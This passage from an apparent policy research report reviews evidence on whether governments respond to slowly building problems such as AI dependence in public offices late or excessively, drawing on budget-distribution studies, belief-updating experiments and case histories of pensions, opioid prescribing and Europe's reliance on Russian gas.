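Friction accounts for more of the pattern than imitation does in both parliament and the media. Once friction is removed, removing imitation as well lowers the score by only 0.004 in parliament and 0.020 in the media. Much of the pattern remains unexplained, and Walgrave and Vliegenthart think this may reflect the limits of human attention. They also admit that an apparent imitator may have heard the same news later.

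The test may overstate the evidence for friction. The counter that tracks the time since the last jump resets to zero at each new jump, and the equation uses the counter's value from the same week as the change. The counter could therefore be registering jumps as well as predicting them. A party also asked about a given issue only once every six weeks on average, so in many of the quiet weeks nobody happened to ask. And asking a question takes an MP very little effort, so the test doesn't directly show whether ministers would copy each other's bans on an AI tool.

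*Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism* examined the budgets of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012 and found that they changed less smoothly than American and British budgets. Their average L-kurtosis was 0.87, against 0.54 for the American federal budget, 0.37 for the British one and 0.40 for the American states. This is harder for the friction theory to explain, since it implies that policy should adjust more smoothly in China, where few people can block a decision by the leadership. In Hong Kong, L-kurtosis fell from 0.713 in 1946–85 to 0.49 in 1985–2007, as elections gained a larger role.

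The study's explanation is poor information. Officials tell their superiors that current policy works, and the state silences critics who would say otherwise. Leaders then learn of a problem only when it threatens the regime, and nobody can restrain their response. To test this, the study used labour disputes as a rough measure of the warnings that reached provincial leaders. Provinces with more disputes per person tended to have less punctuated budgets. Kendall's rank correlation was −0.276, which means that in about 64 per cent of pairs of provinces, the one with more disputes per person had the less punctuated budget.

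The correlation is modest, and labour disputes are an indirect measure. Provinces with many disputes may also be richer or better run, either of which could smooth their budgets. Still, the result suggests that removing friction is not enough when leaders lack information. Even a democracy with a free press could lack information about its AI dependence if nobody records what its offices could still do without their AI tools.

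### Disputes over the method

All of these studies infer a disproportionate response from the distribution of responses alone, which works only if changes in the underlying problems roughly follow a bell curve. A government that responded perfectly to hurricanes would have a very uneven record, because hurricane damage is uneven. Baumgartner and Epp illustrate this with two American programmes. Between 1947 and 2009, disaster relief had 26 changes extreme enough to count as punctuations. Social Security, whose cost depends largely on the slow and predictable ageing of the population, had none. Government income can be uneven too. The L-kurtosis of tax revenue in the American states ranged from 0.407 in South Carolina to 0.983 in Connecticut. Since states must balance their budgets, some of their abrupt changes in spending may simply follow changes in revenue.

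Baumgartner and colleagues reply that a national government faces thousands of largely unrelated problems, whose combined changes should follow a bell curve by the central limit theorem. But the theorem applies to sums and averages, whereas researchers pool the individual budget changes of steady and volatile programmes into one distribution without adding them up. This pooling can produce heavy tails by itself. Suppose every programme's changes follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in nine-tenths of programmes and 30 points in the rest. The pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 25, higher than that of American laws, even if every programme responded perfectly to its own problem.

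Baumgartner and Epp cite work by Breunig, Koski and Mortensen that avoids this problem by scoring each programme separately. In the American budget, L-kurtosis ranged from 0.2 for interest on the public debt to 0.6 for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. In Denmark it ranged from almost zero for welfare to 0.6 for waterways. So even when measured separately, some programmes' budgets do change abruptly, while others hardly do.

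Baumgartner and colleagues also reply that laws, hearings and budgets in one country are all affected by the same recessions and storms, so differences between them must come from the institutions. This is a better argument because it requires no assumption about bell curves. But the L-kurtosis scores show only one large difference to explain, between budgets and everything else.

Kurtosis is also an unstable measure. Jones and colleagues calculated a kurtosis of 85 for American spending authority by programme after dropping changes above 1,000 per cent. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, calculated 468 for the same kind of data, but over a longer period and with a different exclusion rule. In the three-country study, kurtosis is 66 for American Senate bills and 13 for House bills, but their L-kurtosis is almost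 the same (0.23 and 0.21). A few extreme years probably explain the gap in kurtosis between the two chambers.

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, may be a better choice. Applied to policy, it measures how far a few years account for all the change. It is 0 when every year brings the same amount of change and approaches 1 when a single year brings all of it. The table gives both measures for the two ten-year budgets compared earlier and for a third that grows steadily:

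| Growth over ten years | Kurtosis | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point every year | Undefined | 0 |
| 0 and 2 points in alternate years | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing for nine years, then 10 points | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The Gini coefficient has a sensible value for the perfectly smooth budget, whereas kurtosis is undefined because the changes do not vary. Like kurtosis, though, the Gini coefficient does not account for the order of the years or the size of the problem.

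Another objection is that most of these series measure attention rather than the substance of policy. A count of laws treats the Social Security reform of 1950 the same as a technical amendment. Because researchers usually measure each topic's share of the total, a topic can seem to decline when another one grows. Epp and Baumgartner cite a British study by John and Bevan, who concluded that about half the punctuations they had found were procedural or had attracted almost no public attention. Budgets are closer to substance, but they would miss much of what a government might do about AI dependence. A rule that every benefits office must be able to decide claims by hand for a week could transform those offices but barely show up in the ministry's own accounts.

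Epp and Baumgartner also checked whether a few unusual programmes cause the heavy tails. Their data covered 66 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2012, with 3,831 yearly changes and an L-kurtosis of 0.621. They suspected categories such as disaster relief, where spending jumps after an emergency and soon falls back. Removing the nine categories with the most short-lived jumps lowered the L-kurtosis only to 0.560, and removing programmes whose spending follows a legal formula raised it slightly, to 0.632. So a few unusual programmes don't explain the heavy tails, although the 57 categories left after the first check still mix steady programmes with volatile ones.

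### Whether large steps overshoot

A government that overshoots may later have to cut back, so reversals can be a sign of overshooting, which kurtosis cannot show. Epp and Baumgartner classed the top and bottom tenth of all budget changes as punctuations and found that 38 per cent of them lost at least half their effect within four years. The share depends on how a reversal is defined, with 17 per cent almost completely undone within a year and 54 per cent at least one-tenth undone within three years.

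Flink and Robinson (2018) looked for the same pattern in almost 20 years of budgets from over 1,000 Texas school districts. Large rises and large cuts came in pairs more often than would be expected by chance, though the later change did not always fully correct the earlier one. School districts all do roughly the same job, so their budgets are easier to compare than those of disaster relief and Medicare.

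Overreaction would produce such pairs. If the ministry in the model funded 12 posts to replace 8.25 lost clerks and later cut the surplus, its budget would show a large rise followed by a cut that partly reversed it. But a ministry that hired temporary staff to clear a backlog would leave much the same record without having overreacted. Disaster relief had more short-lived jumps than any other category in Epp and Baumgartner's data, and a government responding proportionately to a hurricane would pay for repairs and then stop.

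Steps that last are also ambiguous. They may be late corrections, but an excessive programme can also survive because its staff and beneficiaries defend it. Governments cut back more gradually than they expand, so an overshoot might shrink over many years without a large cut. The budget evidence therefore makes overreaction plausible in a sizeable minority of large steps, but researchers would need a separate measure of need to say how often it happened.

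### Signals that keep pointing the same way

Most of these records mix good news with bad and emergencies with trends. AI dependence would be more like population ageing, because it can build in one direction for years. A doctoral dissertation on policy dynamics found that signals that point the same way for a long time can produce gradual change. This is the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone worried about AI dependence. It seems to contradict the model, in which a steady signal still led to one large step.

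The two are compatible if the government responds fully to each signal as it arrives, as in the model's frictionless case. Social Security now works much like this. A formula sets each person's pension, so spending rises with the number of retirees without new decisions. Across the American budget, Baumgartner and Epp found an L-kurtosis of 0.454 for this kind of mandatory spending and 0.579 for domestic spending that Congress decides anew. But a slow signal doesn't guarantee a smooth response. Medicare also depends heavily on the number of older people, and it had the highest score of any American programme in the comparison by Breunig, Koski and Mortensen.

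The benefits office has no such formula. Nothing obliges the ministry to pay for reserve staff as clerks retire, so each year's loss competes with other issues for officials' attention. This evidence suggests that gradual adjustment to AI dependence is possible, but gives little reason to expect it unless somebody first sets up a routine response.

Pooled records cannot show which course a particular problem will take. Epp and Baumgartner point out that pooling discards the order of events and the details of each policy, and may combine changes that happened for different reasons. Baumgartner and Epp count no extreme change in Social Security during a period that includes the 1950 reform, even though that reform is the theory's own example of a punctuation.

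Researchers also cannot yet say much about which programmes will change abruptly, or when. Epp and Baumgartner tried to predict these punctuations from the type of spending, the size of the programme, the political situation and the number of agencies involved. Each extra agency raised the odds of a punctuation by about 4 per cent, and the number of agencies ranged from 1 to 27. That could matter for AI, which many departments use. But the model explained very little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0 means no improvement on guessing from the average).

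To do better, researchers would have to find out which indicators officials consult and when they add new ones. In 2013, Baumgartner and Epp knew of no study that had done this, and they called it probably the most significant gap in research on the causes of punctuations.

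## Experiments on gradual and sudden signals

In an experiment, the researcher sets the problem and can calculate how much people should change their beliefs, whereas budget records rarely show what the right response to a problem would have been. Experiments can also distinguish failing to notice a change from noticing it but misjudging what it means, two failures that look the same in a budget.

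### Whether people notice gradual change

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office's problem, although one of its authors no longer supports it. In the experiment, 76 people, mostly students, saw a series of photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar, which participants had to approve if they thought it was accurate to within 10 per cent and reject otherwise. In one group, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round as the jump. Both groups then saw identical inflated estimates for six rounds. People who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of these estimates, compared with 24 per cent among those who had seen the jump.

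Even at face value, this result does not show that anyone missed the change. Participants earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved. Each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was wrong. Approving a wrong $14 estimate earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, so even someone who knew it was wrong gained slightly, on average, by approving it.

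A second study, with 74 people, dealt with this problem better. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting, participants made their own estimates and earned money only if they came within 10 per cent of the truth. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. The gradual rise seemed to change what people believed, though it moved their average estimate less than a third of the way to $14.

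In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies and that it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. In the published paper, the statistical test of approvals in the second study counts 200 judgments, but 74 people judging two rounds would make 148.

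People may still notice gradual change less readily than sudden change, despite one failed replication. Gino and Bazerman cite separate vision research by Simons in which people often failed to notice slow changes in front of them. But a civil servant reading a staffing report can look up last year's figure, while someone watching a picture change cannot check how it looked before. These experiments therefore give little support to the claim that officials overlook slow change because it is slow.

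### Noisy signals and unstable settings

The evidence is better on how people interpret a change they are looking for. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked 40 people at the University of Chicago to watch coloured balls drawn from an urn. Each round began with an urn of mostly red balls, but the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones before any of the ten draws. After each draw, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers.

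The right answer depends on the balls drawn and on two facts that participants could see throughout. One is the chance of a switch before each draw, q, which measures how unstable the setting is. The other is how much the urns differ, d. If one urn is 60 per cent red and the other 40 per cent red, d is 1.5 and each ball is a noisy signal. If the figures are 90 and 10 per cent, d is 9 and each ball is a precise signal. After a blue ball, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

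new odds of a switch = (old odds + q) ÷ (1 − q) × d

After a red ball, one divides by d instead of multiplying. If q is 10 per cent and d is 9, a blue ball on the first draw raises the odds from zero to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

Massey and Wu expected people to react mainly to the balls and account too little for q and d, which they call system neglect. Someone who reacts to every blue ball in much the same way will underreact when the balls give a precise signal and switches are common, and overreact when the signal is noisy and switches are rare.

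Participants mostly underreacted. The median revision after a blue ball was 8.4 percentage points, when it should have been 15.8, and participants revised too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of q and d. The hypothesis concerns only where this shortfall is largest. The median revision was 11.6 points instead of 23.1 in the most unstable and precise setting, and 2.2 instead of 5.6 in the most stable and noisy one.

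Whether those figures fit the hypothesis depends on how one measures the shortfall. In percentage points, it was much larger in the unstable, precise setting. As a share of the right revision, it was smaller in that setting, where participants moved half as far as they should have, compared with about 40 per cent as far in the stable, noisy setting. Stronger support comes from a statistical model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers, in which participants gave noisy balls too much weight and precise balls too little.

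In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) repeated the task with 30 people while scanning their brains. This time, people did overreact outright when signals were noisy and switches rare. On average, they treated a 1 per cent chance of a switch as 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 6.5 per cent. They treated a d of 1.5 as about 2 and a d of 9 as about 3.5. Putting those averages into the formula gives the answers below for a blue ball on the first draw.

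| Setting | Right answer | Answer implied by participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signal, switches rare (d = 1.5, q = 1%) | 1.5% | 7% |
| Noisy signal, switches common (d = 1.5, q = 10%) | 14% | 12% |
| Precise signal, switches rare (d = 9, q = 1%) | 8% | 12% |
| Precise signal, switches common (d = 9, q = 10%) | 50% | 20% |

George Wu co-wrote both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. Working separately, Kirshner (2023) tested in *Detecting regime shifts* whether the errors depend on how abstractly people think. Thinking more abstractly reduced overreaction in stable settings with noisy signals but worsened underreaction in unstable settings with precise signals. If this holds in government, asking ministers to consider the big picture could make them react less to false alarms but also less to sound warnings.

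A quarterly series on AI dependence would probably be noisy, because staff leave for many reasons and workloads vary. Suppose each reading is as weak a signal as a ball with d = 1.5, and that the first, third, fourth, sixth, eighth and ninth of ten readings point to growing dependence. If the chance of growth beginning was 1 per cent each quarter, the correct probability that it has begun by the tenth reading is 13 per cent, but participants' estimates imply 48 per cent. If the chance was 10 per cent, the correct probability is 74 per cent and the estimates imply 67 per cent.

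AI use is changing quickly, so the higher chance seems more plausible, and on that assumption the final error is small. However, beliefs would swing too much along the way. The tenth reading, from a quiet quarter, should lower the probability from 79 to 74 per cent. The estimates imply a fall from 78 to 67 per cent, so that single quarter would reassure the ministry about twice as much as it should.

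More precise data would help, though less than it should. If an office switched off its AI tool for a day and counted the undecided claims, it would get a precise signal in a fast-changing setting, the combination to which participants underreacted most. They still learned more from precise balls than from noisy ones (20 per cent against 12 in the table).

An urn changes all at once, but the benefits office loses three clerks a year, so it has no single moment of change to detect. The urn task fits better if the ministry asks whether the office has passed a particular threshold, such as no longer being able to cover a week's outage.

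In the model, forgetting could prevent a government from ever making a large correction. In the urn experiment, Massey and Wu also checked whether participants gave less weight to older balls, and found a small but reliable effect. This is weak evidence for forgetting in government, because the balls appeared within minutes of each other, while a slow problem can outlast the careers of the officials who first noticed it.

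### When there are many possible explanations

Participants in the urn experiments have only two possibilities to consider. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) shows that adding more possibilities can turn underreaction into overreaction.

Ba and colleagues illustrate this with an asset that is equally likely to be good, with a 70 per cent chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. After a rise, the probability that the asset is good should go from 50 to 70 per cent, but people in laboratory experiments usually raise their estimate by less than that. If there are instead five equally likely kinds of asset, with chances of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the probability of the best kind after a rise should be only 28 per cent. The asset's expected chance of rising, averaged over all the kinds, should go from 50 to 54 per cent, compared with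 58 per cent when there are two kinds. The same news should therefore move people less when there are five kinds, but Ba and colleagues predict that people will overreact to it.

In their explanation, people can keep only a few possibilities in mind, so they first concentrate on the one most typical of the news. After a price rise, that is the best asset. In the model, this has the same effect as counting the news more than once. People then calculate imprecisely, which makes them less sensitive to the news. The imprecision has the larger effect when there are two possibilities, so people underreact, but the narrowed attention has the larger effect when there are five, so they overreact.

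Ba and colleagues tested this in preregistered experiments using 2 to 11 bags of coloured balls. Participants generally underreacted with two equally likely bags, but a majority overreacted with three. The share of people overreacting and the size of the overreaction both kept growing up to 11 bags. In the complex cases, the two-stage model captured 92 per cent of the predictable variation in people's answers, while imprecise calculation alone captured 36 per cent. Restricting participants' attention made them overreact more, which supports the proposed explanation and is relevant to governments with limited attention.

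In the same experiments, people underreacted to news they expected and overreacted to news that surprised them. Some moved their beliefs in the wrong direction after expected news. People may also underreact in a complex setting if the news is most typical of a middling possibility.

This applies to the benefits office, whose dependence could be anywhere from none to total, leaving the ministry with many possibilities to consider. Officials would probably read too little into the loss of three more clerks, because it is expected and suggests a moderate problem. They would probably read too much into an outage, because it is a surprise and typical of the worst case. The same minister could therefore underreact for eight years and then overreact within a week, even without lobbying or another minister acting first.

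In the model, a government's response exceeds what is needed to close the gap only if something amplifies it. The bag experiments suggest that individual judgment is one source of amplification, in addition to the cascades that Jones and Baumgartner describe. Individual judgment would enlarge the response to striking news and shrink the response to routine news, so it would not act as a constant multiplier. The experiments did not test judgments of AI failures, so the strength of the effect after a real outage is unknown.

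### Presenting a slow trend

The way evidence arrives also affects how convincing it looks. Massey and Wu build on work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence (how lopsided it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). Suppose a coin lands on one side 70 per cent of the time, but we don't know which side. People find 4 heads in 5 flips more persuasive than 32 heads in 60, although the longer run is better evidence that the coin favours heads. Only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, and it is 3 in the short run and 4 in the long one. The probability that the coin favours heads is therefore about 93 per cent after the 5 flips and 97 per cent after the 60.

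A slow trend in AI dependence resembles the 60 flips because it produces many readings that each show little, while a sudden failure resembles the 5 flips. People who judge by strength will find the failure more convincing even when the trend is better evidence. This explains the neglect of slow problems more specifically than a general blindness to gradual change does, and it does not depend on the penny-jar studies.

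Presenting the evidence differently might correct the mistake. For example, 32 heads in 60 flips is exactly as informative as four heads in a row, so an analyst could report it that way to make the evidence look stronger without overstating it. Showing only the last five flips because four were heads would also make the evidence look stronger, but it would exaggerate its strength.

Replacing a continuous measure with a yes/no one is harder to judge. Suppose 1,400 of the benefits office's 2,000 weekly claims are urgent, so the office needs 28 clerks to decide them without its tool. A chart of staff numbers would show a steady fall from 40 to 16 over eight years. A yearly record of whether the office could decide every urgent claim without the tool would show "yes" through the fourth year and "no" from the fifth. A reader might think something had suddenly gone wrong in the fifth year, although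 the office lost three clerks every year.

The yes/no record makes the losses look faster than they were, but it correctly shows when they began to put urgent claimants at risk. It corrects officials' attention if the cut-off of 28 marks a real change in what would happen to those claimants, but exaggerates the problem if somebody chose 28 only because it made a dramatic chart. The record also hides the first four years of losses, when rebuilding the staff would have been easiest, so officials who relied on it alone would have a new form of indicator lock.

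### From individuals to governments

The participants in the urn experiments were paid volunteers, not government officials, but expertise does not seem to remove the errors they made. Ba and colleagues cite a review by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, who found that professional forecasters, company managers and investors tend to overreact to news, though underreaction is common in some forecasts, including those of inflation and short-term interest rates. Financial forecasters are only a rough guide to how civil servants would react.

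Practice did not remove these errors either. Massey and Wu told participants after each of 18 rounds whether and when the urn had switched, but participants improved only over roughly the first four. A minister might see one or two slow crises in a career, and so would get less practice than the participants did.

Groups can cancel out individual mistakes, but only when their members err in different directions. Massey and Wu had 12 people judge each sequence of balls, and the bias remained in the median answers. A committee that adopted the view of its median member would probably show the same bias.

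An organisation has one clear advantage over an individual, because its analysts can put the formula into a spreadsheet. Using Bayes' rule would have earned an average of $14.23 in Massey and Wu's experiment, while participants earned $11.62. But the calculation requires values for q and d, which the researchers supplied. Nobody knows the equivalent values for AI dependence, which are how often offices become dependent and how reliably falling staff numbers reveal it. A ministry could still use a formula to make its assumptions explicit and keep its judgments consistent, but it would not have a known right answer.

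Misjudged signals could also combine with institutional friction. In the model's gridlock case, the government closes the whole gap in quarter 11. If officials registered only 53 per cent of each signal, the ratio of the actual to the correct median revision in Massey and Wu's experiment, the perceived backlog wouldn't pass the threshold until quarter 19. By then the office would have lost the equivalent of about 14 clerks, but the ministry would think it had lost fewer than eight and fund posts accordingly. The response would be large, but it would come eight quarters later and still not close the gap. The 53 per cent is only illustrative, because the experiment measured beliefs about whether a change had happened, not estimates of its size.

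None of these experiments tests the central claim of Jones and Baumgartner's theory, that leaders have too little attention to look at most problems. The researchers paid participants to watch a single series and gave them nothing else to do. The results apply best to an analyst who already follows AI dependence, or to a minister who has just received the analyst's report. They provide little evidence about whether that report would reach the minister.

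A role-playing game reproduces the pressures on a government more closely, but its evidence is weak. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three lead facilitators remembered from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators recalled that government policy was usually slow and more reactive than proactive. They concluded that states will keep having to catch up with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it.

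Those are recollections, and the game has the stated aim of raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The players were also in a race, not watching dependence build up over years. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so the results may reflect the players as much as governments. No one defined a correct response for judging the players' decisions, so slow policy in the game could have been neglect, reasonable caution or a product of the rules.

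## Case histories of late reaction and overcorrection

A case history can cover both the problem, which budget records leave out, and the government, which laboratory experiments leave out. It can therefore help show whether a large response only closed the gap that had built up or went beyond it. Three slow problems allow that comparison: American pensions in the 1940s, American opioid prescribing, and Europe's reliance on Russian gas. The important facts in each case are what the indicators showed and when, what delayed action, what ended the delay, and how the response compared with the gap.

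### Pensions that fell behind prices

When the American old-age pension began monthly payments in 1940, the law set them in dollars without adjusting for inflation. Consumer prices rose by a little over 70 per cent in the next ten years. The programme also reached only 6 per cent of elderly people in 1940, according to Jones and colleagues. Both shortfalls were easy to see. Greeman Toomey's *Social Security In The 1950s*, a short history from a law firm, mentions that the pension eventually paid less than welfare.

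Much of what Congress did during the decade limited the pension scheme's funding or coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Legislative Histories* list a freeze on the payroll tax from 1942 to 1947. In 1948 Congress removed certain newspaper and magazine vendors from the scheme and blocked a wider definition of "employee", overriding President Truman's vetoes. The two small expansions of the period covered wartime merchant seamen in 1943 and the survivors of veterans in 1946. Republicans objected to using an expanded pension scheme to raise money for the war. Attention to reform also fluctuated, and by 1943 the number of reform bills had fallen to 17, less than a third of the 1941 figure.

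The delay ended without a disaster. Congress cut coverage in 1948 and expanded the programme in 1950, although prices were about as high in both years. Between the two decisions, the Democrats won back both houses in the November 1948 election, and this change in control explains the timing better than a change in the problem does.

The 77 per cent rise in Social Security benefits in 1950 lifted their purchasing power to a few per cent above its 1940 level. Wages had roughly doubled, so pensioners were still further behind workers than they had been in 1940. The law also extended coverage to 9.8 million more workers, according to the Social Security Administration. Truman called further improvements "unfinished business" in a statement quoted in the Administration's *The Social Security Act Amendments of 1950*, and Congress raised benefits by another 12.5 per cent in 1952. The 1950 increase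 was a late correction when measured against what Congress had promised in 1939, though someone who thought the original pension too generous could still call it excessive.

The correction restored the level of the pension but did not repay what people had lost. A pensioner who drew the same monthly cheque throughout the 1940s lost purchasing power worth more than two years' pension. Pensioners who died before September 1950 never received the higher rate.

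### Opioid prescribing

The American health system was slow to react to the growing use of opioid painkillers and then, for some patients, reacted too hard. Deaths from overdoses of prescription painkillers more than tripled between 1999 and 2008, and in 2011 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called them an epidemic. Yet prescriptions rose steadily from 2006 to a peak of 255 million in 2012, or 81.3 for every 100 people, according to CDC figures in PolicyMap's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Opioid Overdose Prevention*.

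The rising number of prescriptions could mean either that doctors were at last treating pain properly, as many pain specialists and drug companies had urged since the 1990s, or that they were creating addiction. The companies encouraged the first interpretation. In 2007 the company behind OxyContin pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug as less addictive than other opioids, yet prescribing kept rising for five more years. Responsibility was also split among the federal agency that approved the drugs, the states that licensed the doctors, and the insurers that decided what to pay for.

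The event that ended the delay is hard to identify. The national prescribing rate began to fall in 2012, after several states had begun to close clinics that sold prescriptions freely and to track patients who collected them from many doctors. The federal guideline that is often credited with the decline, or blamed for it, came four years later.

The CDC issued that guideline in March 2016 as voluntary advice for primary care doctors treating chronic pain. It excluded cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. The CDC advised doctors to think carefully before raising a dose to the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine a day, and to either avoid raising it to 90 milligrams or justify the decision.

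State legislatures, insurers and pharmacy chains then turned these cautions into fixed limits. This change mattered most for people who already took high doses. The guideline's figure of 90 milligrams was about whether to raise a dose, but if a patient had been stable on 180 for ten years, a pharmacy that refused to dispense more than 90 would have halved the dose overnight. Some doctors cut doses quickly or stopped prescribing altogether. In April 2019 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, warned that sudden reductions had led to severe withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. American studies of patient records have since found more overdoses and mental health crises among patients whose doses doctors had reduced. Doctors may have chosen patients who already worried them, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference.

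In November 2022 the CDC replaced the guideline. The agency removed the dose figures from the recommendations themselves, warned against using the new version as a rigid standard, and advised doctors not to withdraw opioids abruptly except in emergencies.

The national opioid dispensing rate fell from its peak of 81.3 prescriptions per 100 people to 46.8 in 2019 and 35.4 in 2024, according to the CDC's *Opioid Dispensing Rate Maps* (2024). This 56 per cent fall was gradual, at about five prescriptions per 100 people a year until 2019 and about two a year after that. A researcher would find no punctuation in this series, because the sudden change happened to individual patients and the national average smoothed it out.

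The national average can't show whether doctors now prescribe too few opioids, because nobody knows the right rate. In 2024 pharmacies dispensed 68.8 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in Arkansas and 21.0 in Hawaii. Differences in age and illness probably don't fully explain this threefold gap, so doctors may be prescribing too much in one state and too little in another.

The case for overcorrection therefore rests on the patients who suddenly lost a stable treatment. The guideline had never recommended this, so for them the response went further than closing the gap required, and many were harmed with no clear benefit. Their treatment loss meets the definition of overreaction, but the overall fall in prescribing does not.

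This case also extends the model, in which the government itself does the amplifying. Here the federal response was fairly measured, but other organisations later amplified it because each had a reason to prefer a simple limit. An insurer can check a number more cheaply than a doctor's reasons, and a doctor who stays under the number is safer from investigation.

Between 2006 and 2017, opioid prescriptions lasting 30 days or more rose from 18.3 to 24.9 per 100 people in the average state, even though total prescribing was falling by the end of that period. Meanwhile, overdose deaths shifted towards heroin and illegally made fentanyl, and the CDC no longer considers prescription opioids a primary cause of overdoses. An official who followed only the total number of prescriptions would have seen steady success from 2012, another example of indicator lock.

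### Russian gas

Europe had two clear warnings about Russian gas long before it fully acted on them. In January 2006, during a price dispute, Russia cut supplies to Ukraine for a few days, and deliveries further west also fell. In January 2009, Russian gas stopped flowing to Europe through Ukraine for about two weeks, leaving Bulgaria and Slovakia badly short. But Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports rose again during the 2010s as Europe's own production declined. It had reached 45 per cent by the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *End of Russian gas imports to the EU* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

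The low price of Russian gas was one obstacle to reducing Europe's dependence on it. S&P Global's *EU grants final approval to end Russian gas, LNG imports* (2026) describes cheap pipeline gas as supporting much of the continent's economy. Governments also disagreed about what the warnings meant. Poland and the Baltic states thought Russia might use gas as a weapon, while Germany treated it mainly as trade and backed a second pipeline under the Baltic Sea even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

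Europe responded in part. From 2010, EU rules required member states to prepare for losing their largest supply route and to make pipelines work in both directions. Lithuania and Poland built terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. Dependence still rose, much as small responses in the model delay a large step without preventing it. But these measures left Europe better able to take the large step when it came, which the model cannot represent.

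The invasion ended the delay, but Europe chose only part of the cut in Russian gas that followed. Russia reduced or stopped deliveries to one country after another during 2022, and explosions wrecked the Nord Stream pipelines that September. According to OSW, Europe's imports of Russian gas fell from more than 167 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 38.5 billion in 2024. The European Commission put the 2024 figure at about 52 billion, but by either count imports dropped by roughly two-thirds or more in three years.

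The remaining Russian gas was harder to remove. EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, and Hungary and Slovakia, which still receive Russian gas by pipeline, objected to higher prices. OSW adds that local partners of Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, profited from reselling surplus gas. The Commission therefore drafted the ban under trade and energy law, which requires only a qualified majority. In the model's terms, it lowered the threshold by changing the voting rule. Slovakia kept some leverage by linking its votes on other sanctions to guarantees about gas.

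Member states gave their final approval on 26 January 2026, nearly four years after the invasion, as The Kyiv Independent's *EU gives final approval to ban on Russian gas by 2027* (2026) reported. The ban comes in stages, and The Brussels Times' *EU takes next step towards ending natural gas imports from Russia* (2026) gives the dates:

| Type of contract | LNG | Pipeline gas |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 25 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
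| Long-term | 1 January 2027 | 30 September 2027, or a month later if storage is low |

Imports did not fall steadily as these dates approached. In July, Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported growing imports, with LNG landing mainly in Spain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands. By early December the EU had spent €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026), which also reported that EU ports expected 17 cargoes from the Yamal plant for November, up from 10 in October. Buyers may have been stocking up before the deadline, though winter demand would also raise imports.

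If the aim is to need no Russian gas, the EU's response has not yet gone further than necessary. The Brussels Times' *Belgium under pressure as EU gives final green light to ban* (2026) put Russia's share at an estimated 13 per cent of EU gas imports in 2025, worth over €15 billion a year. Belgium's imports of Russian LNG had grown, partly because it passes gas on to Germany and the Netherlands. It is harder to judge whether the exit cost more than it was worth.

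The crisis pushed European wholesale gas prices above €300 a megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times their usual level in the 2010s. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, estimated that European governments set aside more than €500 billion to shield households and firms from energy costs. The decision to leave accounts for only part of this expense, because Russia was cutting supplies anyway and much of the expense resulted from earlier dependence.

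But Europe also saved money from years of cheap gas. Suppose that from 2010 to 2021 it had replaced 80 billion cubic metres of Russian gas a year, about half of what it bought in 2021, at an extra €5 per megawatt-hour. A billion cubic metres contains about 10 million megawatt-hours, so this would have cost about €4 billion more a year, or €48 billion over the twelve years. With hindsight, that would have been worthwhile if it had avoided a tenth of the €500 billion. But nobody knew in 2010 that a war was coming. If the chance of a crisis on this scale had been one in five, early action would have had to avoid about half of the €500 billion to pay for itself on average.

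The €5 is a guess, and part of the €500 billion only moved costs from consumers to taxpayers. Still, the calculation suggests that waiting was a gamble that offered real savings and ended badly, rather than a simple failure to see the risk. It also leaves out governments' main argument in 2022, that buying gas helped pay for Russia's war.

A government that watched only Russia's share of imports might replace one dependence with another, because the United States has pressed Europe to buy more American LNG. The regulation accounts for this risk to some extent. Its full title, as given in the European Parliament's *Phasing out Russian natural gas imports*, includes "improving monitoring of potential energy dependencies".

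### How often governments raise false alarms

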